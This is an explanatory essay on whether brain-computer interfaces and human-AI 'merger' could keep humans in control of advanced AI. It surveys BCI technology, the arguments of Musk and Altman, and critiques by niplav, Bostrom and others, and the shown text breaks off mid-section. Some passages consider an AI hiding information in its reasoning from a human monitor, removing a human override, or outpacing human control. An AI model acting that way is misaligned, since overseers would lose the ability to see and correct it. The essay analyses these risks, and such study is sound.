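# Whether merging human brains with computers could preserve human control over advanced AI

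## What brain-computer interfaces do, and what "merger" and "control" can mean

A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that reads brain activity and turns it into commands or data for a machine. Some BCIs also send signals back into the brain. Doctors and researchers develop them mostly for people with paralysis, but several technology leaders have proposed that people could keep pace with advanced artificial intelligence, and perhaps stay in charge of it, by connecting their brains to it. They include Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. People in Silicon Valley call the idea "the Merge", which Vance, in *The Merge*, explains as the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one.

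Whether a merged human would really decide, or only feel that they did, depends on the kind of merger and the kind of control, and people use both words loosely. Much of the proposals' plausibility also comes from existing devices, so it helps to know what those devices do.

### From a neuron to a cursor or a word

Neurons signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. When a person tries to move a hand, neurons in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that commands movement, fire in patterns that vary with the direction and speed of the intended movement. A neck injury can stop those commands from reaching the muscles, but the neurons keep firing. On January 28, 2024, Noland Arbaugh, who had been paralyzed from the neck down since 2016, became the first person to receive a Neuralink implant. As Vance recounts, a surgeon removed a circular piece of Arbaugh's skull, and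 a robot then sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into the motor cortex, right next to the neurons. The implant has more than 1,000 electrodes, according to UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *First UK patient uses thought to control computer hours after Neuralink implant*.

Spike counts are not yet a command. A piece of software, the decoder, translates them. During calibration the user attempts a series of known movements while the software records how often each electrode picks up a spike, and from these records it works out how much weight each electrode deserves. In the simplest kind of decoder, the cursor's horizontal speed is then a weighted sum:

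v = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here xᵢ is the number of spikes at electrode i during the last fraction of a second, and wᵢ is that electrode's weight. A similar sum gives the vertical speed. When the user sees the cursor drift and tries to correct it, the next set of counts changes. *Consent in flux* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) notes that virtually all types of BCI give the user this kind of real-time feedback.

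Speech takes a longer route. An essay on MIT's website, *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, describes a system from 2023 that recorded 192 channels from the cortex of a person who could no longer speak intelligibly. The software counted spikes in slices of 50 milliseconds. A neural network turned the counts into probabilities for each phoneme, the units of sound that make up words, and a language model assembled the likeliest sentence. In outline, such a system looks for the sentence that maximizes

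P(signal | sentence) × P(sentence).

The brain supplies the evidence for the left-hand term, and the language model supplies the right-hand term, the probability of the sentence in ordinary English. If the signal fits "pill" and "bill" equally well, the language model picks the word. So the attempt to speak comes from the patient, but a small amount of AI prediction already helps determine the words that come out. Even with this help, the 2023 system got nearly a quarter of its words wrong.

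Engineers measure the capacity of such a path in bits per second. One bit specifies a choice between two equally likely options, and log₂N bits specify a choice among N equally likely options, so a user who picks one of 32 equally likely keys every second without mistakes conveys five bits per second. Errors and predictability both lower this rate. For example, typing "u" after "q" gives the machine almost no new information. A decoder with good predictive text can therefore produce more words per minute without the person contributing more information.

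### Stimulation, and where the electrodes sit

Everything so far concerns read access, the recording of brain activity. Write access changes brain activity, usually by passing a small current through an electrode so that nearby neurons fire more, less or in a different rhythm. The best-established example is deep brain stimulation (DBS), in which a surgeon places electrodes deep in the brain to treat Parkinson's disease and other disorders. A computer can control the strength, frequency and width of the pulses, but it cannot use these settings to send the patient a sentence, because the current acts on many neurons at once. The patient instead notices an effect such as less tremor or a change in mood.

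Conventional DBS is open-loop, meaning that a clinician chooses the settings and the device keeps to them whatever the brain is doing. A closed-loop device adjusts its own stimulation according to the brain activity it records. Engineers sometimes use "closed-loop" in a different sense, for a user who watches a cursor and corrects it. In Parkinson's disease, the recorded signal is typically a rhythm of 13 to 30 cycles per second in the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain. Software changes the stimulation as this rhythm grows stronger or weaker. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* puts each loop at under ten milliseconds, which is far too fast for the patient or the doctor to approve each change. They can only approve the rule in advance, and the rule itself may change if the controller keeps learning.

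Devices also differ in how close they get to the neurons. Neuralink's threads enter the cortex, while other implants rest on its surface or on the membrane around the brain. Non-invasive devices stay outside the head. Most often they are electrodes on the scalp that record an electroencephalogram (EEG), the blurred sum of the activity of very many cells. Implants generally record more detail, but they require surgery. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* cites 2023 work in which researchers used a brain scanner, another non-invasive device, to reconstruct the rough meaning of language that people heard or imagined, though participants could spoil the decoding by thinking of something else.

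Zhao and Lin distinguish passive BCIs, which measure ongoing brain activity without any voluntary act, from active ones, where the user performs a mental task such as imagining a movement, and reactive ones, where the user attends to something external. This distinction matters for control because, with a passive BCI, a machine can respond to a person who has not asked it for anything.

### Who has an implant in late 2026

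The number of people with implanted BCIs has grown quickly but remains small. Neuralink announced in late November 2026 that it had worked with more than 30 participants and that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared it to start LINK, which the company describes as the first pivotal trial of an implantable BCI in the United States. A pivotal trial is the late-stage study a company relies on when it applies to sell its device. Silverman points out in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that permission for the trial is not approval of the implant, which remains investigational. People with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells behind voluntary movement, may be eligible for the trial. Britain has a smaller study for up to seven people who cannot walk and have great difficulty working a computer by hand.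 UCLH Biomedical Research Centre reports that the study's first participant moved a cursor the day after surgery in October 2025.

China has gone further toward ordinary medical use. On March 13, 2026, its regulator approved NEO, made by the Shanghai company Neuracle, making it the first implanted BCI anywhere to reach the market. Its electrodes sit on the dura, the outer layer of tissue around the brain, above the region that handles movement and touch. When the patient tries to grasp something, a computer decodes the signal and drives a robotic glove. According to BrainFacts (2026), patients must be between 18 and 60, with partial paralysis from a neck injury and some remaining movement in the upper arms.

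The clinical results are encouraging but a little hard to interpret. Fudan University's *World’s First BCI for Hand Movement Approved in China* (2026) reports that grasping improved in all 32 trial patients. One of them, a 40-year-old man named Dong, could eventually write his name without any device, but he had also trained for at least six hours a day, so it is hard to know how much the implant contributed. Yicai Global's *China’s Brain–Computer Interface Sector Gains Momentum as 120 Patients Live With Implants* reports that twelve months after surgery, 81.3 percent of participants had significantly better arm and hand function without external aids. Surgeons had completed 14 commercial NEO implantations by December 5, 2026, and around 120 people in China had lived with some implanted BCI for more than a month. Non-invasive devices had reached at least several hundred thousand patients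 there.

All these implants serve people with serious injuries or illnesses. Healthy people can buy BCI products for gaming or for monitoring their own mental state, but nobody has yet built a device that joins a healthy brain to an AI system as merger proposals imagine.

### Four things "merger" can mean

A merger connects a brain and an AI so closely that the two are said to act as one agent. At least four arrangements are called mergers.

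The most modest kind of merger is a faster input-output channel. The AI stays a separate system, as a chatbot is today, and the person sends it instructions and receives answers more quickly than a keyboard and screen allow. Success means transferring more bits per second. The person still chooses what to send and can still disregard the reply. Existing implants partly provide the brain-to-computer direction for people who have lost the use of their hands or voice.

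Under shared control, the user's decoded signal and the AI's own prediction jointly determine the action. One simple way to combine them is

action = (1 − α) × user's command + α × AI's prediction,

with α between 0 and 1. At α = 0 the machine does exactly what the decoder reads. At α = 1 it ignores the user. In between, a cursor might bend toward the button that the software expects the user to want, and a user who did want that button would find the cursor pleasantly accurate. The speech decoder described above is a relative of this arrangement, since its language model helps to choose the words.

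A more radical proposal would have AI signals enter thought directly. Instead of reading a suggestion on a screen, the person would have the idea, remember the fact, or feel inclined to act. This requires write access to the brain far more precise than any present device offers; the closest existing example is stimulation that shifts a patient's mood. It differs from a fast channel because a person can see that advice on a screen comes from elsewhere and weigh it as advice, but might not be able to tell that an inserted thought came from outside.

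Finally, merger can mean gradually replacing brain functions, with artificial components taking over memory, perception or planning until little of what the person thinks with is biological. This is a thought experiment for now, and it raises the question of whether the original person would still exist to be in control.

Popular accounts conflate these. Vance writes that Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain", but the device reads his motor cortex to move a cursor. Its success is good evidence that a paralyzed person can operate a computer by intending to move, but very weak evidence that an AI could take part in anyone's thinking, because the device does not write to the brain.

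### Three things "control" can mean

"Control" can also mean several things. A person has effective control over an outcome when it depends on what they want, so that it would have been different had they wanted something else. The sense of agency, or felt authorship, is the feeling of causing an action oneself. Formal authority is the recognized right to decide under a law, a contract or a job description.

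Formal authority, the feeling of control and effective control can each belong to a different person, as with an office thermostat. The office manager has formal authority over the temperature. A worker who feels cold turns up the dial by the desk, soon feels warmer, and believes the dial fixed the problem. But an engineer disconnected that dial years ago, and a program holds the whole floor at 20 degrees. Turning the dial down would also have had no effect, and the manager could not have had the temperature raised to 23 because nobody in the building knows how to change the program. The engineer who wrote it had effective control but has since left the company.

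BCIs can cause the same confusion. Zhao and Lin describe a user who goes from saying "I move the robotic arm" to saying "I moved my arm." The user's sense of authorship has really changed, and a patient would probably welcome that, but the change does not show how much of the movement came from the user and how much from the software.

The definition of effective control also has a weakness, because it takes the person's wants as given. If a device changed what someone wanted and then carried out the new wish, the outcome would still depend on what the person wanted, so the person would meet the definition. This problem hardly arises with a fast channel or shared control. But when AI signals enter thought directly, assessing control also requires asking where the wish came from.

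### Delegating a task and giving up authority

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about how much people should let AI decide. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios that people inside the AI company Anthropic commonly believed humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent systems, AI that far surpasses human intelligence. According to Mills, they reason that if AI proves better than people at curing diseases and averting disasters, it would be unreasonable, and perhaps wrong, for people to keep those decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI work at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

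Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He opposes handing governance to AI but has mixed views on letting it complete particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish, and he expects more autonomy for AI to save many lives in some cases (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He wrote that handing over governance would be "a terrible idea" (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). Altman had used nearly the same phrase earlier that month about a gradual handover of society's future (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*), so the rivals' stated positions may be closer than their rhetoric suggests. Axios stood by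 its report. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that support for a handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's own writing and from more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic.

The distinction is useful whatever Amodei privately believes. A passenger in a self-driving car has delegated the steering and given up effective control over it, but still picks the destination, can tell the car to stop, and can go back to driving tomorrow. People would give up authority if the machine also decided where they may go and nobody had the right to overrule it.

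Enough delegation can leave people with little real authority, even if no one formally gives it up. McKee argues in *Who Can Say No?* (2026) that organizations give control away "one delegation at a time". By McKee's standard, control requires someone who can notice when things go badly wrong, contest the decision, halt the system and undo what it did, and who stands to lose something by failing to act. A passenger who never learned to drive, in a city where cars no longer have steering wheels, would fail most of that test despite keeping every legal right to refuse the ride. Amodei seems to accept a version of this worry. Castro reports his concern that if AI builds its own successors with too little supervision, their abilities could advance faster than people can control. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks that much of the industry already expects AI to take increasing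 control of governing bodies and companies. In The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball calls this a "silent consensus", based on a shared intuition that the outcome is inevitable, though not necessarily good.

Musk expects superintelligence to leave humans "like pet Labradors", Mills reports, but he has also backed technology that would amplify the brain with machine computation to preserve a human advantage. On this view, people would not have to choose which decisions to hand to a separate machine, because the machine would be part of them. They would still be delegating, but it would be harder to notice than when a passenger lets a car drive itself. Under shared control, the AI contributes to an action many times a second, and there is no moment when the user hands over control or can refuse to.

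## The case for merger: a faster link would keep humans in charge

Musk argues that people have already begun to merge with machines. Axios' *Elon Musk: Humans must merge with machines* reports that in 2018 he described a person's phone, computers and watch as "a digital tertiary layer" on top of their own thinking. The first two layers are the limbic system, a loose name for older brain structures involved in emotion and in drives such as hunger, and the cortex, which does most of the reasoning and planning. People already use the third layer to store addresses and look up facts, but Musk thinks it is very poorly connected to the other two.

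Musk worries mostly about output. A person can take in a photograph at a glance, but to describe it on a phone they have to type, "moving two thumbs very slowly", as he complained to the blogger Tim Urban. Urban built a long essay around their conversations, Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future* (2017). It compares language to compression software, because the speaker squeezes an idea into a few words and the listener has to reconstruct whatever the words left out. *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* (2021), by the pseudonymous critic niplav, calls Urban's essay the most thorough argument that brain-computer interfaces would help with alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue what the people responsible for it intend.

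In August 2024, Musk told the podcaster Lex Fridman that people communicate at a few bits per second while AI can manage terabits (trillions of bits), so an AI would get "bored" waiting for them. "It's like talking to a tree," he said (Ma, 2024, *Elon Musk says a person with a Neuralink chip could beat a pro gamer*).

Musk sees slow communication with AI as a danger rather than a nuisance because he thinks it affects whether the AI sides with people. If the link is too slow, he told Urban, the AI is "just going to go by itself", and the more it is something "other" than people, the likelier it is to turn on them. In his view, a fast enough link would make the AI part of the person. In 2016 he had already claimed that making such a link available to anyone who wanted it would solve the control problem "because we are the AI collectively". CleanTechnica's *Our Future Will Be Controlled By “Combined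 Will Of The People Of Earth”* (2020) reports that at a Neuralink event in August 2020 he looked forward to a future controlled by the "combined will of the people of Earth". Leonhard's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink is neuroscience theater* (2020) gives a fuller version of the remark, in which he adds that this might be the most important thing such a device achieves.

### An AI that feels like part of the person

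Urban tries to explain what it would be like to be the AI rather than use it. Each person would have a customized AI system in the cloud, connected through the implant. A person with an empty stomach says "I'm hungry" rather than "my limbic system is hungry". In the same way, Urban suggests, someone whose AI solved a problem would think "Aha! I got it", and a disagreement with the AI would feel like being in two minds. He also describes grades of access to stored knowledge. At one of the higher grades, a person knows a fact as soon as they want it and can't tell whether it came from their own memory or the cloud.

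Urban struggled to keep believing this. One night the idea "suddenly clicked", but the next day he couldn't explain it to a friend and was again picturing a separate system that would talk to him. He admits that he partly defers to Musk's track record, which is a weak argument.

### Altman's version

Sam Altman's case is quite different, although people often cite the two together. In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, which has almost nothing about bandwidth, he thinks that superhuman AI will arrive unless humanity destroys itself first, and that two species which both want to be dominant will come into conflict. A merge is therefore "probably our best-case scenario", because it would put everyone on one team whose members care about each other's well-being. Otherwise, Altman guesses, humans may serve as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence (a bootloader is the small program that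 starts a computer's main software) and then fade away.

In Altman's account, merging need not involve surgery. It could mean electrodes in the brain, or "we could all just become really close friends with a chatbot". He believes the process had already begun by 2017. As evidence, he says that phones direct what people do, social media feeds determine how they feel, and he himself had "a very hard time resisting what the algorithms want me to do".

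That evidence counts against human control. If the algorithms on Altman's phone could get him to do things he would rather not do, he was losing effective control over his behavior, and a closer connection to them would presumably have made this worse. But Altman promises only that a merge would prevent a war between two species, not that people would be in charge afterward. Even that depends on the AI caring about its teammates' well-being. An AI that cared about people could live peacefully alongside them without a merge, and a direct link to someone's brain would not make an uncaring AI a better teammate.

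### The argument step by step

Musk's claim is stronger than Altman's and has more parts. Below is a rough outline of it, based on his statements and Urban's explanation of them. The label after each premise shows what kind of claim it is.

1. AI will surpass human intelligence by a wide margin, and people will go on building it whatever the warnings. (a forecast)
2. An AI that stays separate from people may have aims that are bad for them, and they would then be unable to control it. (motives)
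3. It stays separate mainly because people communicate with it too slowly, especially in the outgoing direction. (bandwidth)
4. Brain-computer interfaces can raise that rate by orders of magnitude, and can do so before superintelligence has got too far ahead. (bandwidth)
5. Once the link is fast enough, the AI becomes part of the person and works for what the person wants, as the cortex works for the limbic system. (motives)
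6. Everyone who wants such an extension can have one, so no government, company or dictator monopolizes AI. (politics)

From these Musk concludes that there would be "billions of individual human-AI symbiotes" who together make the decisions about the future.

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of Caltech reject the third premise because they think human thought is itself about as slow as human speech. Urban had a reservation about the fourth. He pointed out to Musk that a computer would still think vastly faster than a person, even one with a whole-brain interface. Musk agreed, and replied that more bandwidth would not solve all problems but was "directionally correct". By his own later figures, an implant that raised a person's rate 1,000-fold, from 5 to 5,000 bits per second, would still leave an AI at one terabit per second 200 million times faster. niplav thinks interfaces offer only a gain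 by some fixed multiple. Such a gain disappears as soon as the AI improves by the same multiple.

The fourth premise also includes a deadline. Musk told Urban that "the pace of progress in this direction matters a lot" and that digital superintelligence should not get too far ahead of a merged interface. He expected people without disabilities to be able to use one in eight to ten years, between 2025 and 2027. At the end of 2026, every Neuralink recipient is a patient in a trial. Regulation could cause further delay. In Axios' *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI* (2019), Kenneth Shepard, who researches brain-computer interfaces at Columbia University, said that the US regulator requires an implant's benefits to far outweigh its risks. The benefit of brain surgery is much smaller for a healthy person who wants to type faster than for a paralyzed person who regains the use of a computer.

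The argument depends most on its fifth premise, because the earlier premises are about speed and the conclusion is about whose wishes prevail. Speed alone doesn't support that conclusion. Two lawyers on opposite sides of a divorce can talk all day without coming to want the same thing, and if one is much cleverer, the other may do better by talking less. The argument therefore needs a further reason why a fast link would make the AI want what its human wants. The only one Musk and Urban give is the analogy with the limbic system.

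### Does the limbic system control the cortex?

The analogy has some force because it gives an example of a simple system directing a more intelligent one. A hungry person can use their cortex to read menus, compare prices and book a table, all to satisfy a drive that involves no understanding of restaurants. If the cortex works for the limbic system in this way, perhaps a superintelligent AI could work for the cortex, without the human part needing to follow the AI's reasoning.

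niplav calls the comparison "leaky". An optimizer, in the sense niplav uses, is a system that searches for whatever actions best achieve its goals, and niplav objects that nobody should model the limbic system as a more intelligent optimizer than the cortex with different goals. An unaligned AI connected to a person would be exactly that. The wording puts the AI in the limbic system's place, whereas Musk puts it in the cortex's, but the objection works equally well the other way round. The limbic system is not a weaker agent that has somehow managed to supervise a stronger one with other aims. The two evolved together in one body, share a blood supply and die at the same moment, so the cortex has never had a separate project to pursue. An AI in a data center would carry on perfectly well if its human died.

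The cortex also does not always satisfy the drives it is said to serve. Someone who wants to lose weight may take a drug that suppresses appetite, which reduces the hunger instead of feeding it. An AI that stood in the same relation to a person's wishes could satisfy some and remove others, and the person would have no complaint afterwards in either case.

Urban's observation that people say "I'm hungry" makes it plausible that an AI's contributions could come to feel like a person's own, but it doesn't show that the person would stay in control. People also say "I" about cravings they wish they didn't have, so a drive can feel like part of them and still push them in a direction they haven't chosen. An AI that felt like part of a person might do the same.

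niplav's broader complaint is that nobody has written down what merging with an AI would consist of. One could use a human's ratings as part of the AI's goal, replace the part of the AI that makes long-term plans with a human who makes them, or let the human overwrite the AI's decisions. All of these are at least definite proposals. niplav thinks that the last would give the AI a strong incentive to remove the human's override, unless something else had already made the AI safe.

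### Wide access and the combined will

The political premise came from a two-part plan. According to Urban, Musk thought AI would give its owner unbreakable power, and since he couldn't stop people from trying to build it, he wanted as many people as possible to have it. He and Altman founded OpenAI, then a nonprofit, to publish its advances for everyone, and Neuralink would make AI an extension of individual people. In 2018 Musk called the aim a "democratization of intelligence", so that governments and large corporations would not monopolize it.

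This is a fairly good argument against monopoly. If millions of people have comparable AI, they can defend themselves against any one person who misuses it, and Urban thinks these checks would outweigh the danger of making everyone more powerful. But wide access gives much less protection against an AI that goes wrong by itself. Urban assumes that AI would be "widely distributed and varied in its goals". If most people instead subscribed to the same few models, a fault in one model would affect a very large number of brains at once. Urban's AI also runs in the cloud, so some company would have to operate it.

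The first half of the plan has also gone badly by Musk's own account. OpenAI was set up to spread AI widely and act as a counterweight to Google. In July 2026 Musk told The Economist that founding it, and the later departure of the people who started Anthropic, had accelerated AI, "which wasn't really my intention". According to the summary accompanying the transcript, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he also criticized Altman for turning OpenAI into an $800 billion for-profit company. A company selling implants seems just as exposed to the same commercial pressures.

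There is a difficulty with the "combined will" too. Musk told Urban that if AI is linked to the will of a large number of humans, the outcome would be one they desire, "because it would be a function of their will". This doesn't follow. Suppose that

outcome = (1 − α) × (average of what people want) + α × (what the AI wants),

with everything measured on a scale from 0 to 100. If α is 0.99 and every person on Earth changes their mind from 0 to 100, the outcome moves by one point. It is still, strictly speaking, a function of their will, but they have almost no effective control over it. A fast connection between the people and the AI doesn't settle the value of α. Nor does it settle how to combine the wishes of people who disagree, which is what elections and parliaments are for.

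The average would also include only people who had accepted the link, which Musk has always described as voluntary. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Altman expected many people to go on living much as before while at least some "plug in". If a plugged-in minority controlled the world, some humans would be in control, but not the people of Earth as a whole.

Musk and Altman are not the only ones to favor merger despite such gaps. According to Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, it is hard to imagine humans keeping a collective grasp on the world without several breakthroughs, including a faster fusion of people and machines. Musk used similar reasoning when he asked Urban why anyone would go in another direction. This argument by elimination is only as strong as the case against the alternatives, and it gives no reason to think the remaining option will work.

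### What Merge Labs is building

Altman has co-founded a research company in this field, Merge Labs, in a personal capacity. On January 15, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was taking part in the company's first funding round. The announcement, *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), gives Merge Labs' long-term mission as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence to maximize human ability, agency, and experience". The round raised $252 million from OpenAI, Bain Capital, Gabe Newell and others, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans And Machines* (2026).

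Merge Labs wants to avoid the main drawback of existing implants: their electrodes pick up only nearby neurons and damage tissue as they go deeper. It tells job applicants that its interfaces will connect with neurons "using molecules instead of electrodes". The founders' first idea is to put designed proteins into neurons that would make each cell's activity detectable by ultrasound from a distance. Ultrasound can reach many centimeters into the brain, compared with a few millimeters for the most aggressive current implants, and co-founder Sumner Norman says it can still resolve details of a tenth of a millimeter. Single neurons are smaller than that, which is presumably why the proteins matter. Ultrasound can potentially change brain activity as well as record it.

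Most of this technology is not usable today. No current gene therapy could spread the proteins widely enough through a brain, and one adult dose would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. The first device might sit on the membrane around the brain, and the first users would be patients. Alex Blania, another co-founder, told Core Memory that there is "still a lot of scientific risk" and that the work will probably take many years.

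Blania started the company in the belief that AI systems as capable as humans across the board may arrive soon, and that a device which helps people imagine and understand more would make that technology "meaningful to us". This is a sensible goal, but it isn't control over AI. The company's mission doesn't promise control either, although the word "agency" suggests something closer to it. A person could have more ability and a richer experience and still have no influence over what the most powerful AI systems do.

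OpenAI's announcement also bears on Musk's third premise. In it, OpenAI predicts that high-bandwidth interfaces will benefit from AI that can "interpret intent" and work reliably with "limited and noisy signals". As with the language model in a speech decoder, whatever the AI fills in does not come from the person, so a smoother interface doesn't necessarily convey more of the person's will.

### Musk's remarks in 2026

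Musk still promotes brain implants as a way for humans to keep pace with superintelligent systems that might go awry. In late January 2026, *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price* (Olson, 2026) described his plan to increase production of Neuralink's chips for this purpose. Olson also writes that Alexandr Wang of Meta wants to put off having children until such technology can augment their intelligence.

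A few days later, in an interview with the podcasters Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison, Musk said that he did not expect humans to stay in control. Patel asked whether a small minority of humans would still control the AIs. Musk answered that if humans had, say, 1 percent of all intelligence, it was difficult to imagine them in charge. Asked again, he said it would be "foolish to assume that there's any way to maintain control" over silicon intelligence a million times greater than biological intelligence. He thought people could still try to give AI the right values. Because humans are more interesting than rocks, he hoped that an AI built to understand the universe would be curious about humanity and want to see how it develops.

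Musk repeated the forecast to The Economist in July. The editor, Zanny Minton Beddoes, asked if he was sure that humans would no longer be in control in ten years. "I think it is unlikely", he replied. The answer was ambiguous, but he added that it is hard to imagine chimpanzees in charge of a much more intelligent species. He said his philosophy at this point was "let's enjoy the ride".

The Patel interview is hard to reconcile with the original claim, even if "humans" in these interviews means humans without implants and merged humans count as AI. On that reading, Musk could consistently expect unmerged humans to lose control and human-AI symbiotes to have it. But in the Patel interview he was comparing amounts of silicon and biological intelligence, and merging everybody would leave the biological share as small as before. His remedy also treats the AI as a separate being whose values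 people must hope to get right, whereas in 2017 he wanted to merge so that nobody would have to rely on a separate AI's values.

At a Neuralink presentation in July 2019, Musk warned that even a benign AI would leave people behind, and offered the interface as a way to "go along for the ride", as Vice's *Elon Musk Announces Plan to Merge Human Brains With AI* and SiliconANGLE (2019) reported. A year later he was talking about the combined will of the people of Earth. He held both the weak claim, about going along for the ride, and the strong one, about collective will, for years before asserting only the weak one in the 2026 interviews.

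Even the weak claim has changed. In 2019 the implant was supposed to be how people came along. In February 2026 Musk told Patel that he wanted to ensure that humans are "along for the ride" and "at least there", but he relied on the AI's values to achieve this. Unlike passengers in a self-driving car, these humans apparently cannot choose the destination, and having implants makes little difference to that. Musk seems to have given up the claim that humans will stay in charge, but he has kept the product and has not quite said that the claim no longer supports it.

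### A more modest use: teaching an AI what people value

Even if everything depends on an AI having the right values, brain-computer interfaces might help to give it those values. Robert Long's 2021 post, *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment*, follows an unpublished draft by Borg and Sandberg in separating three ways the technology could matter for AI. The first, enhancement, means making people cleverer, for example by letting them hold eleven things in mind instead of seven, as niplav suggests. Its weakness is that the people racing to build more powerful AI would become cleverer too. The second, merge, is the proposal of Musk and Altman, which Long found unclear and "quite unpopular in the AI safety community". The third, alignment aid, means recording brain activity to train an AI better. It only requires reading signals from the brain, and Long thinks that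 existing devices outside the skull might be enough, whereas a merge would require breakthroughs in implants.

To see what brain data could add, it helps to know how developers commonly teach an AI what people prefer. They show a person two answers, A and B, and ask which is better. From many such choices they train a model that gives every answer x a score s(x), such that

P(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B))).

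If two answers have equal scores, the person has a 50 percent chance of picking either one. If A scores two points higher, the person will pick it about 88 percent of the time. The developers then train the AI to produce answers with high scores. Each choice conveys at most one bit of information, and it can't show whether the person was delighted with A or found both answers slightly disgusting.

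Long describes several uses for brain recordings. A recording made while a person reads could replace their yes-or-no verdict with a richer signal of approval. An AI that learns by imitating people could learn to imitate some of their brain activity as well as their words, which might lead it to think in human concepts rather than produce the same sentences through a nonhuman process. The extra data could also narrow down which values are consistent with a person's behavior. If someone gives money to a beggar, for example, brain activity might help distinguish compassion from embarrassment.

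But the signals don't come with labels. To learn which pattern means approval, researchers have to record people who are approving of something, and they usually find that out by asking. The brain data therefore has some of the same errors as the ordinary reports it was supposed to improve on. It is also unclear how much of a recording is relevant. Long passes on a question from Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, about how much meaningful data, excluding noise, a person with an interface produces in half an hour compared with a person at a keyboard.

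Noise is the easier problem. If the errors in separate readings are independent, averaging four times as many of them cuts the typical error in half, so patience or better sensors will eventually help. Inconsistent preferences are harder to deal with. Suppose that someone prefers a quiet job to a well-paid one, a well-paid job to a prestigious one, and a prestigious job to a quiet one. A score for each job would have to satisfy

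s(quiet) > s(well-paid) > s(prestigious) > s(quiet),

and no numbers do. A perfect recording would show all three preferences very clearly and would still not show which of them the AI should go by. Somebody has to decide that, perhaps the person after some reflection, and until they do there is no settled wish for the AI to learn.

niplav doubts that the brain stores values in a usable form at all. Alignment researchers distinguish terminal values, the things a person wants for their own sake, from instrumental ones, which they want as a means to something else. An AI that confused the two might go on piling up money for someone who only wanted it to buy a house. niplav thinks it unlikely that the brain keeps terminal values clearly apart from instrumental ones and from mere habits, and notes that they may have no single location. Still, collecting the arguments made niplav somewhat more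 favorable to research on interfaces for alignment, by a factor of about 1.5, though still not convinced.

Facial expressions, pupil size and heart rate are cheaper sources of similar information. The safety researchers whom Long asked in 2021 knew of nobody using even these, partly because there was so much left to try with language alone. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* describes a two-hour workshop, with a keynote by David Dalrymple, that collected possible approaches and ranked them by feasibility, timing, cost and likely effect on alignment.

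A contributor to the 2023 forum discussion *Brain-computer interfaces and brain organoids in AI alignment?* objects to the whole approach, denying that difficulty understanding human values is what makes AI hard to align. Better data about what people want is useful to an AI that is trying to do what they want, but it would be just as useful to a con artist, who needs to understand a victim's wishes without intending to fulfill them.

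## The case that a merged human would be outpaced and then left out

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument against relying on brain-computer interfaces before Neuralink existed, in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about how AI might come to exceed human intelligence and what could go wrong. He thinks joining a brain to a computer is unlikely to produce something far more intelligent than an ordinary person. *SRG 4*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarizes his reasons. Implants carry substantial health risks, the senses and muscles already move information in and out of the brain in a way that is hard to improve on, and even with a faster connection, something else in the brain would probably limit performance.

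The retina alone sends nearly 10 million bits per second, and a large part of the cortex makes sense of them. A cable that delivered more data would be of little use unless the brain's machinery for understanding it also improved. Bostrom argues that anyone who could build a replacement for all that machinery would have built a human-level AI, which would work just as well outside a skull. He also doubts that people could download thoughts from one brain to another, because each brain represents concepts in its own way. Sending ideas from a computer directly to a brain would presumably be difficult for the same reason.

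Musk could answer part of this, since the retina is an input and he worries mostly about output. Also, as niplav points out, Bostrom's chapter is about whether interfaces could create a superintelligence. It leaves open whether that superintelligence would want what people want. The objections that bear directly on control come from niplav's own 2021 survey, which gathered arguments that had mostly circulated as short Twitter posts. niplav claims no expertise in neuroscience or alignment research, but most of the arguments are simple enough to judge without it.

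### A faster keyboard

According to niplav, most merger proposals only speed up the exchange between a person and a computer. Someone at a keyboard can already rate an AI's answers, examine its inner workings and study how it behaves, and could do these things faster with an implant. If none of these activities gives an AI the right goals, doing them faster won't either. An auditor who reads twice as fast will catch more careless errors but will still miss a fraud that looks correct.

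niplav does concede that enough extra speed can make a difference in kind. A linked person might be able to follow an AI's reasoning as it happens and notice an undesirable line of thought, such as an attempt to hide information inside innocent-looking steps. Someone who sees a bad plan forming can stop it, whereas someone who reads the log the next morning may be too late. This would be a real gain in safety, but only if the AI thinks in a form that a person can follow.

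A merged human could keep up only with an AI that thought slowly enough. Carl Shulman, who has written about AI risk for many years, argues in *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’* (2023) that people are limited by how fast they think, and doubts that communication is the bottleneck. He expects that an advanced AI that was trying to help would understand ordinary speech perfectly well. If the AI was not trying to help, he thinks linking it directly to human brains would be a bad idea.

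### How long a head start lasts

As niplav objects, a gain by a fixed multiple lasts only until the AI has improved by as much. How long that takes depends on the AI's rate of improvement. If its ability doubles every T months, and the interface multiplies the person's ability once by k, the AI catches up after

t = T × log₂k

months, where log₂k is the number of doublings it takes to reach k.

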